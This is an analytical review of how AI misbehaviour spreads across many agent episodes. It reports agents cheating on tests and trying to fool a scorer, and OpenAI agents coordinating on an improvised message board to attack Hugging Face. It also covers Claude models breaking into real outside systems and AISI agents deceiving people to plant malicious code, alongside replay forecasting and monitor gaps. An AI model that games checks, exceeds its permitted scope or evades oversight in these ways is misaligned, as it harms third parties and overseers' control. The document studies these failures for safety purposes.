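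The evidence so far concerns mistakes and style. In the few cases where researchers have put models from different developers in the same misalignment scenario, the responses varied much more. In the research sabotage scenario described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro often interfered covertly, while ten of the other models never did. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, while most OpenAI agents in that position cheated. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Mixing providers may therefore help more against misaligned goals than against ordinary errors, but researchers have tested too few scenarios to be confident.

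### Common cause or contagion?

When two episodes go wrong, they share a common cause if the second would have gone wrong even if the first had never run. Otherwise, the first caused the second, which is contagion. Two Grok replies that both followed the obsolete instructions had a common cause. Grok 4's answer about its surname was contagion, because without the earlier posts there would have been no meme to find.

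The answer is often a matter of probability. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and the researcher varied the number of accepted cheats in it:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Share of cheats in the second group due to contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
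| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

The last column is the increase divided by the second rate, assuming that seeing a cheat never discourages an agent from cheating. For gpt-5.6-luna, nearly half of the cheats would have happened even if the agents had not seen a cheat, because the faulty test and the instructions were enough to cause them.

The two mechanisms need different remedies. With a common cause, stopping the first bad episode doesn't prevent the others, so the developer has to remove the trigger. With contagion, removing the first episode's output may be enough, but rejecting it and leaving it in the record is not. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the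 number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to stay honest. No label marked any cheat as accepted. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Only six agents in each network had the planted cheater as a neighbour, about 3% of those free to choose, so the 11% must include many who cheated for some other reason. Even so, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

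The habit did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate for an empty record.

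Contagion raises the expected number of bad episodes, which clustering alone does not. If each bad episode causes r others on average, and r is below 1, a single one leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) in total, counting itself. That is two if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the number can keep growing until no susceptible agents remain or somebody intervenes. A test that runs each episode in isolation misses the episodes that go wrong because of others.

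Many real cases would mix the two. If one agent writes a bad note in a shared file and 1,000 others read it, all 1,000 failures depend on the first episode but not on one another. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* says that one misaligned model can be enough if it leaves behind work that influences others, and reports preliminary results in which frontier models sometimes continued misaligned actions already under way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* takes the Hugging Face attack as a sign that when one instance becomes misaligned in its context, others are likely to follow. They might be copying it or responding to the same conditions.

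## What happened when many agents met the same conditions in 2026?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were responding to the same conditions and also copying one another. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string, the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest count of what followed. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI working through about 1,300 transcripts and the 1.2 million entries that agents had left on a shared message board.

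### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. But they all installed software from the same package repository, and late on 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could use the repository to leave messages for the others. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

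Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting these flags, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool this check.

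On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Other agents hoped that private data on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

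OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 6% of them used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Of the 1,200 agents that used the board, 58% joined the attack. The figure that has drawn the most attention is for the 533 agents active on the board in the main phase. Over 90% of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

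Those 533 had all been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. By then the board had been running for more than two days and some of its early users had already finished, so the gap between 58% and 90% probably reflects a difference in opportunity. The count of 700 is also less certain than it looks, because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to classify the transcripts. They found several of its mistakes late and expect that others remain.

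### Separating the common cause from the contagion

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The second figure could be lower because an agent may get the correct flag by a route that the task forbids. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

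An impossible task wasn't enough by itself to lead an agent to the board. If OpenAI spread at least 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had one of the 198 impossible tasks. Even if every agent on the board came from that group, only about a quarter of those 4,400 found it. How long an agent could work also mattered, since OpenAI found that agents with a higher reasoning-effort setting were more likely to take part.

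The agents also shared habits from training. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the shared repository asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents were leaving similar notes a day later. OpenAI's later reviews found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says that training reinforced the behaviour.

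OpenAI then accidentally ran a crude experiment on whether agents would rebuild the channel without the earlier messages. Heavy agent traffic knocked out the repository on 4 July, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By late afternoon on 8 July, agents were leaving messages in the new repository, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of the first board, started the one that became the main board. The second wave can't have copied the first from its messages, because none were left. The agents rebuilt the channel because they had the same weights and met the same kind of obstacle.

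Contagion between agents explains how they responded to the conditions they shared. One agent found both the credentials and the way into the server, and most of the 700 agents would have had neither without the board. Some agents also assigned work to others. A single coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

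The timing supports the same conclusion. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose to over 90%. If 20% would have taken part anyway, the news accounts for about 78% of the participation, by the method applied to Vaid's figures earlier. This estimate leaves out any influence the board had on the first 20%, who were using it too. But agents in several separate runs had worked out on their own that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks, so some would have gone looking without encouragement.

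The agents' written reasoning shows both influences. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators didn't check the classifications closely. One agent that had recognised the attack as out of scope wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

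The board also changed what some agents were trying to achieve. Several of the group's projects needed experiments that would probably ruin the run of whoever tried them, and agents volunteered. Some of them pressed others to do the same, usually agents that had little budget left or had already seen their flag and thought the scorer would fail them. Nobody had given any agent the task of helping the others cheat. Doing so was closer to a new goal than anything an impossible task would produce alone, and that goal came from the other agents.

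Nobody knows yet how much of the attack was contagion, because there is no comparison group. The investigators found most of the transcripts for their final analysis by searching for the board's name, so they have almost no data on agents that faced an impossible task and never found the board. Vaid's experiments did have a comparison group, and in them a single accepted cheat in the shared record made agents much more likely to cheat.

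Not every model follows bad advice from other agents. Anthropic built a simulation of the attack, with a task that no agent could complete honestly and a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight production Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking (earning the reward for a task without doing it as intended) attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, but the result fits the idea that training had made OpenAI's research model more likely to respond as it did.

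OpenAI describes the incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It was rare as a share of everything OpenAI runs, but not among this model's long runs on blocked tasks with a shared repository, because agents had been improvising message boards there since May. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the repository this way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

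### Anthropic's seven runs

Anthropic's incidents are a much clearer case of common cause. In four incidents across seven runs, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open each time. No prompt listed which systems were in scope.

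| Model | Runs | What went wrong with the task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | It made its target unreachable by accident and couldn't abort | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It failed to find the flag in the intended target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one |
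| Internal research model | 1 | The target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring systems, then stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its chosen route needed a public software repository | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed |

In three of the four incidents, the model overreached after a task was blocked or failed, as happened at OpenAI. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. Anthropic later replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it quit within four turns of finding its target gone.

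The four Opus 4.7 runs show how copies can go wrong together without communicating. All four had the same weights and the same fictional target, and they settled on the same real company. Anthropic replayed one transcript from several points in the attack and let the model continue. It acted against the company again in 69% of replays, although in most of those it only read data. This figure is close to an elicitation probability, since the context barely changed between replays. A notice on the company's system saying that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. There may also have been some contagion, as the model found accounts on the system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created.

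Context also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. During its run, it kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The model had clearly said so for about 1% of them during the run. The same weights could recognise the real internet, yet dismiss the evidence for it far into a task.

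In the original run, the internal model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, for up to ten more actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic notes that the model might still be likely to stop eventually if its decisions within an episode are fairly independent, but that it could continue indefinitely if they are correlated. Over ten such stretches, its chance of stopping would be 43% if the stretches were independent, but still 5.5% if they were perfectly correlated.

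After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes, tests unrelated to security and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent launches). A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The seven runs amount to about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched.

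Anthropic's first search covered a narrower pool of roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The pool left out a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident.

Anthropic then recreated the conditions in simulation, with a misconfigured task that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%, Claude Opus 5 in 31%, and Opus 4.7, the model in four of the seven real runs, in 22%.

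If the simulated rates held in the real tests, seven bad runs would imply only about nine runs under such conditions at Mythos 5's rate, or 32 at Opus 4.7's. Either number would be a tiny share of 481 million. The real conditional rate was probably lower, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour in the simulation. Every harmful run there also involved a model that correctly thought the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic doesn't report how many real runs had open internet access and a blocked task but did no harm, even for the test that Opus 4.7 ran, so nobody outside the company can say whether four runs went wrong out of five or out of 500.

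### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

On 28 July, the security team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of the 122 runs in one evaluation, or 8%. The report at one point describes the runs as repeats of a single challenge, but it also explains that AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), also refers to "two of AISI's cyber challenges", so the 122 runs covered two challenges.

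The models differed greatly in how often their runs went wrong. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no bad runs in 44, which is weak evidence that they are safe. If they shared those runs evenly, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of bad runs of over a quarter.

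If Mythos 5's runs were independent, a 95% interval around its 21% would extend from about 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is wider because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had made, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, which included inventing people to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

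In a number of AISI's runs, the agents also shared a misconfigured prompt, which led them to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards this behaviour, but some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI hasn't published separate figures for runs with and without the faulty prompt, which would show how much it raised the rate of overstepping.

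### One set of events, several rates

Each incident has several correct rates, depending on which episodes count in the denominator:

| Incident | Episodes counted | Bad episodes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | All agents launched | about 700 of at least 20,000 | at most 3.5% |
| Hugging Face | Agents that used the board | about 700 of 1,200 | 58% |
| Hugging Face | Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | over 480 of 533 | over 90% |
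| Anthropic | All transcripts searched | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic | Security tests with possible internet access, first search | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI | All runs | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI | Mythos 5 runs | 9 of 43 | 21% |

Anthropic's one in 69 million is the clearest example of an average that hides a high conditional rate. Nearly all of the 481 million transcripts come from episodes that had no open internet, no hacking task and no dead end. If Anthropic had added another 481 million harmless training episodes to the search, the rate would have halved without any change in the models. (The pool also counts transcripts, and one episode with several subagents can leave several of them.)

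The average rate of one in 69 million would be a good forecast for another 481 million transcripts with the same mixture of conditions. It would be a very bad forecast for a day when someone ran 100 copies of Mythos 5 in another misconfigured test. The expected number of bad runs among those 100 would be practically zero at the average rate, 82 at the simulated rate, and 21 at the 21% rate that AISI observed in its own tests.

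The agents in the Hugging Face rows passed through two conditions in turn, a sequence that the formula for a single trigger leaves out. First an obstacle sent them exploring, and then a board gave them somewhere to go. By the estimate above, at most about a quarter of the agents with an unsolved task found the board, while over 90% of those that settled on it joined the attack. Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives the right average only if the conditions stay the same. The second condition would not have existed without a shared repository, and far more agents might have reached the board if it had been more prominent.

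### How far the cases generalise

All three cases were security tests with reduced safeguards, in which the agents were told to break into something. OpenAI and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, and Anthropic's models ran without the equivalent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its research models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of the baseline when they ran with the software and system prompt of its Codex product. If that result holds up, the rates above are a poor guide to how customers' agents behave.

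The behaviour also appears outside hacking tasks. OpenAI's first improvised board arose during a training task about a protein file. Anthropic tested its models on ordinary software and data work that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox, the enclosure that keeps an agent away from other systems. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. As in the other simulations, the auditor set up the difficult situation on purpose, so these rates are also conditional on an agent facing it.

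The rates are biased upwards because people know about the 122 runs as a result of something going wrong in them. If AISI had run nine other similar evaluations of the same size with no incident, the rate across all ten would be 0.8% instead of 8%. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could move the figure either way. Anthropic's wide search partly avoids this problem because it covered transcripts that nobody had reason to suspect, but it could find only the trouble its scans recognise. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

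The agents mostly pursued their assigned tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and no attempt to hide anything. AISI's agents did deceive people, and one edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone confronted it, but AISI concludes that it did this to solve the challenge. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score by cheating. These cases are good evidence that reckless pursuit of a task can occur in many episodes at once. They are much weaker evidence on whether many agents would take up a goal opposed to their instructions. The closest evidence for that is the agents on OpenAI's board that gave up their own runs to help the others cheat.

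## Can a shared trigger be found before release?

Anthropic tested its models at length before the 2026 incidents but never gave them the kind of task that triggered the incidents. A developer can look for such triggers by running the new model on recorded conversations, which gives realistic rates of misbehavior, but only for situations that have already come up. It can also test the model in invented situations, which can cover new ones but doesn't show how often they will arise.

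### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message. The kept text is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
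3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The last step is unusual, because most safety tests produce no figure that later events could contradict.

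Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss because it occurs only when the model believes nobody is testing it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 99 to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real should therefore misbehave about as often in replays as in use.

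### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised the forecasts afterwards using an improved simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, they worked out what the forecasts would have been.

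The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. In 13 cases, a fault's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that earlier models had failed on, were correct in seven of the 13. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as hate speech, because the existing tests don't cover misaligned actions. With misaligned actions included, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes correctly.

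The forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). One of the best forecasts was for lying about tools, which occurred 65 times per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. But many rates barely changed between the two models, and on average the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

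The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 21 times as high. It was triple the GPT-5.2 rate, although the forecast implied a fall to about a sixth of that rate.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment. The users' messages were now the right ones, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment, which turned out to be the source of most of the large errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than the one that serves customers. They have since changed this. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

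The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a detection threshold of about 0.003% of replies, or 29 per million. This assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a kind that occurs at the threshold rate appears 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. For known kinds, OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

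The assumption that the audit detects new faults rests on one example. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that model's deployment. The prefixes came from conversations with an older model that didn't do this, so replaying old conversations can reveal new behavior. The example doesn't show whether replay can reveal how a model responds to situations those conversations don't contain.

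### What recorded traffic cannot contain

A trigger adds its exposure times its conditional rate to the average, and a replay of past conversations uses the exposure from the period when they were recorded. If no recorded conversation met the trigger, the forecast leaves it out, however high the conditional rate. Williams and colleagues note that changes such as new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal shifts could make past traffic a poor guide. They also warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden jumps in model capabilities. The factor of 2.5 measures ordinary drift in what people asked between two consecutive releases.

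Even a trigger that recurs occasionally will usually be missing from the sample. In the deployment described earlier, one episode in 1,000 goes wrong on one day in 1,000, and none go wrong on other days. Suppose the trigger is somewhere in the recorded text, and a developer samples 700,000 prefixes evenly from two weeks. There is a 98.6% chance that those weeks include no bad day, in which case the forecast is zero. If they include one, 50,000 prefixes come from that day and about 50 replies go wrong, so the forecast is 71 cases per million, when the true average is one per million.

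Sampling from a whole year would raise the chance of including a bad day to 31%. But that day would supply only about 1,900 of the prefixes, and about two replies would go wrong, well short of the ten the audit needs. OpenAI found signs that using only the most recent traffic would make ordinary forecasts more accurate, but a shorter window makes the method weaker for rare events that affect many episodes at once.

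A developer can at least test planned changes by inserting them into old conversations, for example by swapping in a new system prompt. Anthropic could have done this with the limit on message length that it added to Claude Code. This method would not have helped xAI, which accidentally restored Grok's obsolete instructions.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools act on a world that has since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI instead has a second model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on the 120,000 runs of its coding agent mentioned earlier. They gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model tried to tell real runs from simulated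 ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. Random guessing would give 50%.

The original run helps in finding triggers because it records failures such as a service outage, and the researchers observe that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. A simulation of this kind could therefore replay a fault that hit thousands of agents on one day, if the sample included that day. But it couldn't reproduce the message board at OpenAI, because the method regenerates the end of each run separately and no simulated agent reads what another has written.

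In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested forecasts based on badly outdated conversations. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. This worked surprisingly well for ordinary chat, and even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the right rate. Across all categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. That multiple is doubtful, because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight categories that includes those six. Larger errors for agents' work do make sense, since two thirds of the old conversations had at most two user messages and hardly any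 involved long work with tools.

### Tests built from the 2026 incidents

In its assessment of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that contained signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

Similar behaviour had appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the ground that the website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model responded by fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other people's accounts. So a blocked task in an environment that looked fake had brought out the behaviour before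 release, although the training environments really were fake. Anthropic wasn't tracking this sort of reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents.

Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, where it earned the reward only by accepting failure. The other had not, and its rewards also discouraged unnecessary questions to the user. The second version scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls dropping the practice tasks a mistake, which probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The pre-release tests included no hacking task of the kind that would have exposed the weakness, so an important difference between the versions looked like random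 variation.

Anthropic's new tests simulate the incidents described earlier, and the models rank very differently from one test to the next. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of the hacking runs but never tried to leave its sandbox in the software tasks. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 27% for hacking and 70% for software. Both tests give an agent a task it can't properly finish, so one would expect them to bring out much the same weakness. If results carry over this poorly between two such similar triggers, a good score on a known trigger is weak evidence about an unknown one.

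Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in these tests arise in deployment, so the tests measure how often episodes go wrong under those conditions, but not how often they go wrong in deployment. The company plans to add more impossible tasks, runs lasting thousands of turns, and settings with several agents.

Tests built from known incidents also lose their value if a developer trains the model to pass them. Anthropic's April update describes a precaution against this. When monitoring exposes a problem, staff build a simple test that recreates it and use that test to develop a remedy, but they train on data separate from both the test and the monitoring. Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's August report, which argues that risk is low by examining eight specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe. He thinks the argument would generalise only if Anthropic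 had not designed its defences with those eight in mind.

### Searching for triggers nobody has met

The hard part of finding a failure is thinking of the situation that triggers it. After that, a tester often needs only a few runs. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs at AISI. At that rate, ten runs have about a 90% chance of including at least one failure, whereas a random sample of all the model's episodes might need to include millions of them for the same chance.

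A shared trigger is harder to find when it is a combination of conditions. Anthropic's incidents needed an open internet connection, a prompt stating that there was no internet access, and a task with no reachable solution. If a tester lists 20 such conditions, each harmless alone, they form 1,140 possible combinations of three. Testing each combination 100 times would take 114,000 runs, and by the rule of three, 100 clean runs would only rule out a failure rate above about 3% for that combination. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

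Automated search helps by focusing on promising combinations. An investigator model tries a scenario, reads how the model under test responds, and adjusts. In one Anthropic test, an automated investigator working without human help found seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in an older Claude model. One of the three it missed was deliberate underperformance on research, which is easy to mistake for lack of ability. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to undermine Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones.

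The audit missed the model that slipped bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The researchers had chosen a behaviour they expected to be hard to detect. But its trigger is ordinary, since long projects routinely use one memory file for many sessions. An investigator that starts each test afresh would have no particular reason to try reusing a memory file.

A developer can sometimes reproduce a trigger by changing a model's internal activity, without building the situation that would cause it. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with the thought that a situation might be a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. This is some evidence against misalignment that appears only when the model believes the stakes are real. Anthropic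 acknowledges that it has no direct proof the technique would expose such misalignment, and it didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests.

### Does a model carry on what another began?

Searches for a shared trigger mostly test what makes the first episode go wrong. When agents share files and messages, a developer also needs to know what the next agent does when it finds misconduct already under way.

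In the proposed tests, the tester takes a transcript in which an agent has begun to misbehave, cuts it just after the misconduct becomes visible, and presents it to the model under test as its own history. The tester then records whether the model continues the misconduct, stops, or reports what has happened. AISI's alignment team has built a version that tests for research sabotage in simulated codebases and also checks whether the model's stated reasoning matches what it does. Researchers have proposed extending the tests to the other ways one agent's work reaches another: summaries an agent writes when its context fills up, memory files, shared code, messages and web pages.

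Anthropic's April update already contains one such result. An outside partner gave models the record of an AI research project that contained small acts of sabotage, and an early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. Anthropic considers the finding material but notes that the initial bad behaviour was artificial. A model may also notice that it didn't write the history attributed to it, or treat the exercise as role-play, and either could raise or lower the result.

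Even a low rate of continued misconduct matters, because many later episodes can read the same note or file. If a bad note reaches 50 later episodes and 1% of them continue the misconduct and leave a similar note, each bad episode causes 0.5 more on average, and the chain dies out. At 3%, each causes 1.5 more, and the misconduct spreads until somebody intervenes. Few tests of ordinary size could distinguish these rates; two failures in 100 runs, for example, are compatible with both.

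Anthropic has also trained Mythos Preview on tasks in which the misbehaviour had already happened, rewarding the model for admitting what had gone wrong and avoiding further damage.

### What the companies' risk reports assume

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks that the companies' risk reports have a gap where this subject should be. They commonly assess a model's alignment before deployment and then estimate the risk as if the motives found at the start would last. An AI with largely benign motives at the start could acquire dangerous ones from its context later, and those could spread from instance to instance. Mallen went through five companies' reports to see how they deal with this:

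| Company and model | What Mallen found |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 | No substantive analysis of the risk of losing control of the model |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | The same |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The same, but with more relevant evidence, for example on monitoring |
| Meta, Muse Spark | An overall assessment of that risk, with no mention of spread during deployment |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | A largely good analysis of spread, which later sections ignore |

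Mallen largely accepts Anthropic's conclusion for Mythos Preview, but not for later models. Mallen objects that Anthropic's overall assessment never returns to the subject.

Mallen also anticipates two replies. First, a company might argue that nothing like this happened in its last few deployments, so it is unlikely in the next. That is reasonable if the next deployment resembles the last ones, but models keep becoming more capable, and Mallen expects greater capability to make such spread possible. Second, a company might argue that an AI which takes up a bad goal by chance will do so at a bad moment and get caught. Mallen answers that instances without a good opportunity may not try, so attempts would be concentrated where they can succeed. He adds that an instance whose goal ends with its own task might take more risks because it can't wait for a better chance.

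Mallen wants Anthropic to treat spread between instances as a separate route to harm, and to discuss how stable a model's motives are over a deployment in its overall assessment. The eight routes in Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz lists them, don't include spread.

The criticism of the April update is fair, although the update does state that the remaining risk lies in changed conditions.

 

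### Anthropic's case for pilot use

If the assessment missed a dangerous disposition in Mythos Preview, either the model hid it or the assessment never triggered it. Anthropic considers hiding unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets over long conversations. To find dispositions that the assessment didn't trigger, Anthropic relies on pilot use, in which its staff use a model for real work under monitoring. That work "likely includes opportunities relevant to all our risk pathways", so a disposition that such opportunities trigger has a good chance of appearing. Because the work is real, Anthropic also thinks this evidence isn't distorted by models behaving well when they recognise a test. However, some real work can still look like a test to a model, as 5.4% of real conversations did to GPT-5.2.

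Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the model whose planted fault the audit missed. Its staff don't currently work in a way that would trigger the bugs, so a real model with that fault would do no harm inside the company until somebody introduced a new tool or scaffold.

The argument is good for triggers that recur in the staff's ordinary work. It is weaker for a trigger that appears on a few days a year, which a pilot lasting some weeks would probably miss. Anthropic says that pilot use may be less varied and less adversarial than its tests. The pilot also provides little evidence about customers, who bring their own tools and files.

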